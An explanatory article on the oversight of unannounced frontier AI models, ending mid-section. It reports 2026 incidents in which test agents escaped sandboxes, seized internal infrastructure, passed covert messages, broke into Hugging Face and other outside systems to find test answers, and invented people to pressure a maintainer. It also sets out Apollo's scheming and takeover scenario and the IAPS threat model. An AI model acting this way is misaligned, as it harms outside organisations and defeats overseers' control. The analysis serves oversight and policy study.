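# Oversight of AI models that are tested but never publicly announced

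## What is an unannounced AI model?

An unannounced AI model is one that a developer trains and runs without telling the public it exists. Some go on sale weeks or months later, and others never do. The practice matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their developers usually use them internally before anyone else can. In July 2026, one such model, a research prototype at OpenAI, drove an intrusion into another company's systems during a test.

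"Unannounced" and "unreleased" mean different things. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of a model named Astra because of possible cybersecurity dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public knew about Astra but could not use it. By contrast, outside customers were already trying Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), but the public learned of it only because Anthropic had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store.

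### From training run to release

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of that work is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing tests. The developer saves copies along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. "The model" is therefore a family of versions, and outsiders mostly see the last one. During training, few people beyond the research staff need to know that any of them exists.

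A model can interact with other software before its training is finished. Companies now train models to work as agents, which means connecting them to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and letting them carry out a task over many steps. Developers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that gives it something to act on and should keep its actions away from outside systems. They leave some gaps in this isolation on purpose, since a programming task may need a software package that the sandbox lacks. In its account of training runs in May and June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it let models fetch packages through Artifactory, a third-party package manager that it hosted itself. For a fraction of samples, it also let models delegate work to other agents.

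Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, overlaps with training because the developer can test any snapshot of the model. More people learn about the model at this stage. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers in areas such as cyberattack and loss of control.

Testers run some of these tests with the safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do, because a thief or a clever user might get past the safeguards. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others. With these in place, a low score on a hacking test could mean either that the model cannot hack or that a safeguard stopped it from trying. OpenAI gave this reason for running the July test without its production classifiers and with the models' refusals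 turned down (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). Such a test puts a very capable model with few restraints in a sandbox, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox and on whoever is watching it.

Internal deployment begins when a company's own people use the model for real work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines it as making a system available for use only by the organisation that developed it, a definition adapted from an earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review first, its first such review, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. It then opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. At this stage many employees know about the model, and it has access to far more than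 before. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal models and their users can often access training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, security controls, private code, and the model weights themselves.

Testing is hard to separate from internal deployment. A researcher who asks a new model to fix a bug is both testing the model and using it for work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists this ambiguity among the gaps in current rules, because a company can describe a system it already uses internally as exempt "research".

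The next stage may be limited access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. At this stage, the model can act on other organisations' systems with their consent, and their staff know about it, sometimes before the public does.

Public release can happen in steps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, when it offers hosted access, and when it publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its model Kimi K3 when it announced the model, and published the weights eleven days later. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* explains that under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and can limit and monitor how people use it. Once people have downloaded the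 weights, the developer cannot take them back.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observed that many company safety policies, and much of the work of outside evaluators, focused on checks before a model's public release. METR, itself an evaluation group, compared this to crash-testing cars. This approach suits a product that mainly endangers its buyer, but it works less well for a model that has already been writing code inside the company for six weeks when the test results come out.

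### Training computation as a legal threshold

A law that applies to frontier models has to define them, and legislators have mostly done so by the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for pretraining at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and just short of the 10²⁶ in the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53.

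Legislators like computation as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the chips it has booked and how long it plans to use them. Capability tests require a model that already exists, and experts disagree about what the scores mean. A computation threshold also suits unannounced models because a model reaches it during training, whether or not anyone outside the developer has heard of it.

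The number of training operations is still a crude proxy for a model's ability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a threshold that once covered only the strongest models may later cover middling ones and miss a small, efficient model that is dangerous. Developers also keep the count in their own records, which outsiders cannot see. Crossing the threshold determines only how a model is classified. The duties attached to that classification determine whether the developer must tell anyone, and many of them begin at release.

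### Why a model stays out of public view

The simplest case is a model awaiting release, such as Astra. By early September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The launch of such a model usually brings documents and outside scrutiny.

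A research prototype is a model that its developer doesn't intend to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of them, Model 2, appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold. Anthropic's staff nonetheless used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A developer can also change how it labels a model. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI described the stronger of the models behind that month's intrusion as "pre-release", but a week later it wrote that the model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. The change may simply have been a correction, but the public had only OpenAI's word for either description.

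A company may also hold back a model that it could sell. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale largely because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and browsers. Cost can also be a reason to hold a model back. The leaked draft described Mythos as expensive to run and not ready for general release. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), partly because releasing the original would let competitors distill it too. Companies may hold a model back only temporarily. By September, Anthropic was updating later releases under the Mythos name.

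Sometimes the public knows a model only through something it did. In May 2026, OpenAI announced such a model's result on the unit distance problem in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ = 0.014 works. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's researchers had given the model the problem only about two weeks earlier.

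OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. It said only that the model was new, general-purpose and not built for mathematics, and gave no name, training computation, safety results or release plan. Earlier, in the summer of 2025, the company had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the leading school mathematics olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that the company was not going to release it for months. A result like this is good evidence that a strong model exists, but it doesn't show what else the model is doing.

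### How long the hidden period lasts

The dates for Mythos Preview are unusually clear. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the announcement came exactly six weeks later, on 7 April. A leak on 26 March cut the period of secrecy to thirty days, though neither figure includes training time.

The time before release varies widely among other models. Delaney and colleagues give about six months of internal use for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and at least three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5, counting only the time that METR had access. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* adds that OpenAI kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. It suggests that such long waits have become rare because competition now pushes companies to sell a model soon after they finish testing it. That is plausible for models intended for release, but it does not apply to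 Model 2, which has no release date. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August in a risk report covering the period to 15 July, so even this voluntary disclosure came a month after the period it covered.

Weeks are also a poor measure of how much stronger the hidden models are than public ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, but it compared only public models. The evidence on internal models is mostly descriptive. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability, so outsiders are unlikely to get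 a precise figure.

The strongest claim about the gap between unreleased and public models comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the report includes no measurements, so "far more powerful" is the judgement of people who have seen the models. The claim has some public support, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150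 years.

If companies kept their models internal, internal deployment would no longer be a step toward release. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the interview study expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology, and concentrates power in whoever holds the strongest models. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of this point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

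### What a developer might have to disclose, and to whom

Calls for transparency about such models mix up several different obligations. A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority that a model exists or has reached some stage, before anything has gone wrong. If such a duty had applied to internal deployment, Anthropic would have had to notify an authority around 24 February. An incident report is made after something has gone wrong. Publication means making information available to anyone, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview system card. Delaney and colleagues work on another form, the periodic risk report, in which a developer explains why it considers its internal use of models safe. The developer does this at intervals and whenever it deploys a substantially stronger model internally.

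A regulator can receive confidential information and act on it if the law gives it the power to. Delaney and colleagues would put a company's defences against rogue employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them would help the next rogue employee get around them. The public cannot order a company to change, but its attention still affects companies. Kwon and Casper argue that companies often make real improvements once a problem with a released product becomes visible, and that internal deployment removes this pressure entirely. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, considering both public documents and private reports to regulators.

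Affected parties, the people or companies whose systems a model has reached, need less information but need it sooner. They need to know which account and which flaw were involved, and what to shut off. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it had told a software vendor about the flaw its models had used to get out of the sandbox, but it did not name the product. The public learned a week later that the product was Artifactory.

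## What happened when models under test reached outside systems in 2026?

Between spring and late July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outsiders' computer systems or misused their websites while in training or under test. Only two of the models that broke into an outside organisation are known to have been unannounced: a research prototype at OpenAI and a research test model at Anthropic. The rest had public names or remain unidentified.

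### The warnings inside OpenAI

The best-documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026, with a timeline precise to the minute. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately examined the models' behaviour, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

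The problems began in training, two months before the July intrusion. Some tasks depended on files that agents could not reach from their sandboxes. On 12 May one agent left a note in Artifactory, the package manager, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents in other runs found the note and left their own, using the package manager as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. That same day, agents in unrelated research wrote files to Hugging Face under other people's accounts. OpenAI has found no link between those files and the July intrusion, but they show that its agents had misused Hugging Face accounts before then.

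Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the runs continued.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the package manager to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of the package manager the day before, and they kept it for another week.

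Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package manager offline. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found signs of the administrator-level compromise, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By then two groups of employees had seen the message board, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. A company can hardly tell a regulator what its incident leaders don't know, so any duty to report would have depended on employees passing the information to them. Still, the leaders knew on 5 July that agents under test had seized control of a piece of company infrastructure, which was serious in itself. The company patched the flaw and restarted the tests two days later.

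OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The company had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

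### The intrusion and its discovery

On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the package manager, which had an outside connection that the sandboxes lacked. They were looking for answers to the test and reasoned that Hugging Face might host them. They had a strong incentive to look for answers because the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198.

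Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The unannounced research model was responsible for most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, were also involved, and one of them copied private data into a public dataset. Some agents found the message board and refused to take part.

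Hugging Face noticed the activity before OpenAI did, stopped it, and published a notice on 16 July. Willison, a software developer who collected the early documents on his blog, quotes Hugging Face as attributing the attack to an automated security-research system whose language model was "still not known". OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

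OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. There was not yet any sign that Hugging Face was involved. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, but in the meantime agents had gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A second unannounced model, used only internally, was responsible for this escalation. It came from the same family as the forthcoming Astra but had different post-training.

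OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the break-in to OpenAI's models on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI acted within a day of having the evidence, but it had taken a week to discover that its models had broken into another company, and by then Hugging Face had been investigating for days.

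OpenAI announced the incident before it had finished shutting the model down. Its staff reported that all workloads in the model's family were closed by 23 July, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model. On 28 July it told the public that the prototype was deactivated, but the next day it found one more version from the same family still running.

### What OpenAI told the public, and when

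On 28 July, a week after calling the main model "pre-release", OpenAI relabelled it as a prototype it had never meant to release. It also wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the August report, the prototype was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. The new label matters for oversight because a prototype with no planned launch will not go through the launch checks that a pre-release model would eventually face.

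For a week, outsiders had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. On 28 July Hugging Face, the victim, published the first long account, a post-mortem to which OpenAI had contributed. According to Fortune (2026), it was 23 pages long, while OpenAI's own update that day had seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first statement.

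According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation while arguing that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

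All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers before release. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was live. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning in all four runs eventually noted that the target was real, and it carried on.
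- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

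Only the last of these models was certainly unreleased. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are publicly known. Either may have been awaiting release when it ran, since Irregular tests models before deployment and Anthropic did not date the individual runs, but that is not enough evidence to count them as unannounced. The unreleased model was also the one that stopped. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but rightly added that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

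Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. The company did not name the model. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the Irregular tests, but OpenAI's post uses that name only for a separate British case, so it remains unclear whether the model in this case was publicly announced.

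Meta's disclosure came at about the same time. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Meta said that a configuration error by the testing firm had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access. That model also has a public name, but it is unclear whether it was already public on the day of the test.

Google's case was the last to become public, fifty days after Anthropic's. On 18 September, Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, adds that in late July Irregular had told the developers concerned, so Google had known for about seven weeks before its case became public. "Gemini" is a product line, so the name alone doesn't show whether this version was unreleased.

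Irregular also waited to publish its account until its customers had made their own statements, which it explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* was out of respect for their processes. This is a normal courtesy from a contractor, but it meant that the one organisation able to see that several announcements described the same fault was slow to say so publicly.

Irregular has a plausible explanation for why nobody noticed the incidents for two or three months. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, nearly all of them permitted, and ordinary monitoring tools flag the permitted ones too. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The rate appears lower in Anthropic's figures, at 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, although that total was not limited to Irregular's tests.

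### The UK government's own test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, which it described in its *Incident Report*. Its staff had told agents to break into a simulated network. They had left internet access on so that the agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

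In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

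Neither model was an unannounced one. AISI tested both in configurations that customers cannot buy, but the public knew that both existed.

AISI's security team spotted strange data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and warned the code-hosting platform GitHub before going public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to 4 August. That was quick compared with the other cases, but the test had begun four days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face incident public. The same news had prompted Anthropic to re-examine its transcripts within two days. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to revisit its judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

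### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI reviewed past runs and also found an intrusion in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

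Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the case nine days after the email. The government made the case public on 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

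The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the 84 days between the intrusion and the email. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had the intrusion on record. The other 29 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face in that time, which promised better incident response, and then took another fifteen days to write to Services Australia. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last two weeks of delay before the public found out.

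OpenAI later apologised. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, the company said it had meant to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in detail, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny also reports that the model reached four Australian government systems.

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that there is no evidence that the agent reached personal records, but they seemed to differ on what else it did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Albanese accused the model of writing files to an internal server, and that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. An email of 10 September, which ABC News later obtained, largely settles the point. In it, OpenAI's security team told Services Australia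 that the model had created "a small test file on the server" and read it back.

It is unclear whether this was an unannounced model. Information Age calls it an internal agent without the usual safeguards, which could equally describe a research prototype or a commercial model with its safeguards off, like the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in July. The case was a testing accident, but it cannot yet count as evidence about unannounced models.

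### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language website for programmers. They did not need to break in, because anyone can edit the site. They left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Other OpenAI agents had done much the same with the package manager, but DSEwiki was somebody else's website.

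The public learned of the takeover of a German wiki from outside research published on 4 September. Three days later, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but declined to say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called the timing "the whole question". If OpenAI filed before 4 September, a regulator knew about the takeover before the public did, which is how confidential reporting is supposed to work. If it filed afterwards, the outside research may have prompted the report. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating further.

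OpenAI confirmed the incident and argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the company had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but acknowledged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories. It is unclear whether the model behind these agents had been released.

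### The dates side by side

All dates are in 2026. A dash means that neither the developer's account nor the press coverage cited above gives a date.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | — | 16 July (Hugging Face, source unknown); 21 July (OpenAI) |
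| Anthropic, Irregular tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular tests | May | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | — | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular tests | May | Late July, from Irregular | — | — | By 7 August |
| Google, Irregular tests | May | Late July, from Irregular | — | — | 18 September |
| AISI's own test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | AISI is a government body | 4 August |
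| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (same email) | 24 September |
| German wiki | Spring | — | — | By 7 September | 4 September (outside researchers) |

In the Irregular cases and the Medicare case, the longest delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not shorten that delay, but it would have made a difference in the weeks that followed. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which was already investigating publicly, within a day of finding the evidence. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which had not noticed anything. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that developers take longer to notify victims who don't yet know about an incident.

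### One supplier's error or several escapes?

Irregular disputes the impression, easily drawn from the news by mid-August, that models were escaping from many laboratories. It maintains that its customers' announcements all refer to the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". In a statement quoted by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it also denied that there had been any "sandbox escape". The website that shared the fictional company's name had such weak security that most frontier models could get into it, so Irregular thinks the incidents reveal little about any particular model. Constantin similarly concludes that if one misconfigured environment caused four companies' incidents, the problem is largely one of managing suppliers.

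The Irregular cases at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google show that four competing developers had come to depend on the same contractor's environments, and that one mistake by that contractor could expose outside companies to all of their models at once. Because they involve the same contractor, the cases should not be counted as four independent pieces of evidence that models escape.

Anthropic's three incidents, however, came from three different test scenarios, so Irregular overstates its case when it traces the issue to a single one. In one incident, the model reached its victim by uploading malicious software to a public registry, which had nothing to do with a fictional company's name. The common factor was the open internet connection, which explains how the models got online but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after its own reasoning had noted that the company was real.

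The supplier explanation does not apply to the other cases either. EDRM (2026), a legal-technology organisation, republished an analysis from early August that warned against treating the disclosures as one repeated failure, because the controls had failed in different ways. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic's and Meta's models found a connection that should have been closed. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot had an overly permissive list of approved sites. AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

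The Hugging Face incident is therefore the clearest case of models breaking through a barrier into another company's systems, and an unannounced OpenAI prototype did most of it. Agents running a commercial model also took part, so the incident does not show that unannounced models are more prone to such behaviour. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be unusually persistent, then set it tasks that no model had solved, with its safeguards reduced.

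## What can go wrong while a model is used only inside a company?

A prototype that OpenAI never released broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Other harms could happen without a model leaving its developer's network. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could sabotage the company's own code. An employee could use a strong model for private ends, or someone could steal it. A model that helps build the next one could pass on its errors. A company could get so far ahead in secret that governments have no time to prepare. Some of these harms have partly happened, others have appeared only in experiments, and the most extreme are forecasts.

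### Apollo Research's argument

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the internal version of a model may be more dangerous than the version on sale. Developers can use a model internally before they add safeguards, and they may be tempted to because safeguards often make a model less capable. Concern for their reputation and customers pushes companies to make products safe, but it pushes them less when only their own staff use the model.

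The internal version may also have much wider access. For example, it may need to edit the developer's training code, which a customer's agent cannot do. Apollo expects companies to grant this access because the most valuable job for a strong model is AI research, where it can speed up the development of an even stronger model.

Apollo sees two dangers in this. People could lose control of a model that is "scheming", meaning it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. People could also use a perfectly obedient model to gather power that nobody outside the company can see or check.

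In 2025, Apollo acknowledged that its account of internal models was speculative, because companies published so little about them. Later disclosures have supported its premises better than its conclusions. Anthropic has confirmed that it keeps versions of models without safeguards, and OpenAI's agents have misused their access to internal systems. There is much less evidence that models scheme over long periods, or that anyone has used one to seize power.

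### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sort the dangers by means, motive and opportunity. Means is the ability to cause harm, including the ability to hide it. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to cause it undetected, given the permissions and monitoring in place.

The suspect can be the model, which IAPS calls "autonomous AI misbehavior", or a person with privileged access, which it calls an "insider threat". These are its two threat vectors. Harm requires all three risk factors and at least one of the vectors:

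(means and motive and opportunity) and (AI misbehaviour or insider threat) → harm

The harm can be sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, or theft of the model's weights.

Suppose a company asks an unannounced model to write the safety tests for its successor. The model has the means if it can write a test that looks sound but misses a particular fault. It has a motive if its training rewarded it for getting code past tests, whether or not the code worked, so that it tends to write tests that are easy to pass. It has the opportunity if the only reviewer is another copy of the same model. The result is sabotage, because staff trust the successor for passing the tests even though the fault remains.

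Removing any one factor prevents the harm. A competent human reviewer who checks every test would remove the opportunity. A weaker model would lack the means, though it would also be less useful. An insider could cause the same harm. For example, an engineer with a grudge could ask a version of the model without safeguards to write the flawed test. The engineer would then supply the motive, and the model would supply most of the skill.

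A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe by ruling out a single factor, but IAPS warns that some of these arguments weaken over time. The claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause harm becomes less true with every generation. The claim that the developer's controls would catch misbehaviour depends on how seriously someone last tried to get past them. IAPS expects arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, but motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour during tests.

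The factors are also connected. Staff give a more capable model wider permissions because it is more useful, and it may also be better at hiding a bad motive. Three independent barriers that each had a 10 per cent chance of failing would all fail one time in a thousand, but the chance is closer to one in ten if one jump in capability can defeat all three.

The scheme leaves out failures that nobody intended, such as a model writing bad code because the task was too hard. Some of the 2026 incidents also don't fit it well. In the Irregular tests, people had left an internet connection open by mistake, and the models' "motive" was largely the hacking task they had been given. A company that looked only for malicious models and malicious staff could miss such accidents.

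### A misaligned agent with the company's permissions

Apollo illustrates loss of control with a hypothetical agent whose mission is to "improve AI R&D". It first cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and less supervision. Then ethics reviews slow its experiments, lawyers raise questions, and some staff want to change its goal. Whenever it quietly works around one of these obstacles, its results improve, and training reinforces the workaround. Eventually, evading oversight and gathering resources become habits. It might then hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring software, or hold back safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone notices, it may be running so much of the company that removing it is very difficult.

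OpenAI's agents have already taken the early steps. During tests, they took administrator control of internal systems, and some found ways around limits on internet access. But they were mostly trying to get answers to test questions, and no public evidence suggests that they had a longer-term plan.

The evidence for scheming comes from experiments, including controlled tests cited by Apollo in which frontier models schemed, though incompetently. Researchers also use "honeypots", situations that appear to give a model an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. These tests can show that a model is capable of deception, but because the situations are staged, the results are weak evidence of how often it would deceive anyone during ordinary work.

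The later steps, in which an agent entrenches itself and takes over the company, are a forecast. They depend on whether a model rewarded for taking shortcuts develops a lasting drive for resources and freedom from oversight. Apollo thinks this is plausible because resources and freedom help with almost any long-term goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But developers can train against the shortcuts they catch, and a model that cheats on tests will not necessarily develop that drive. This is hard to settle by observation because a model that schemed competently would look much like a well-behaved one.

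### Insiders and theft

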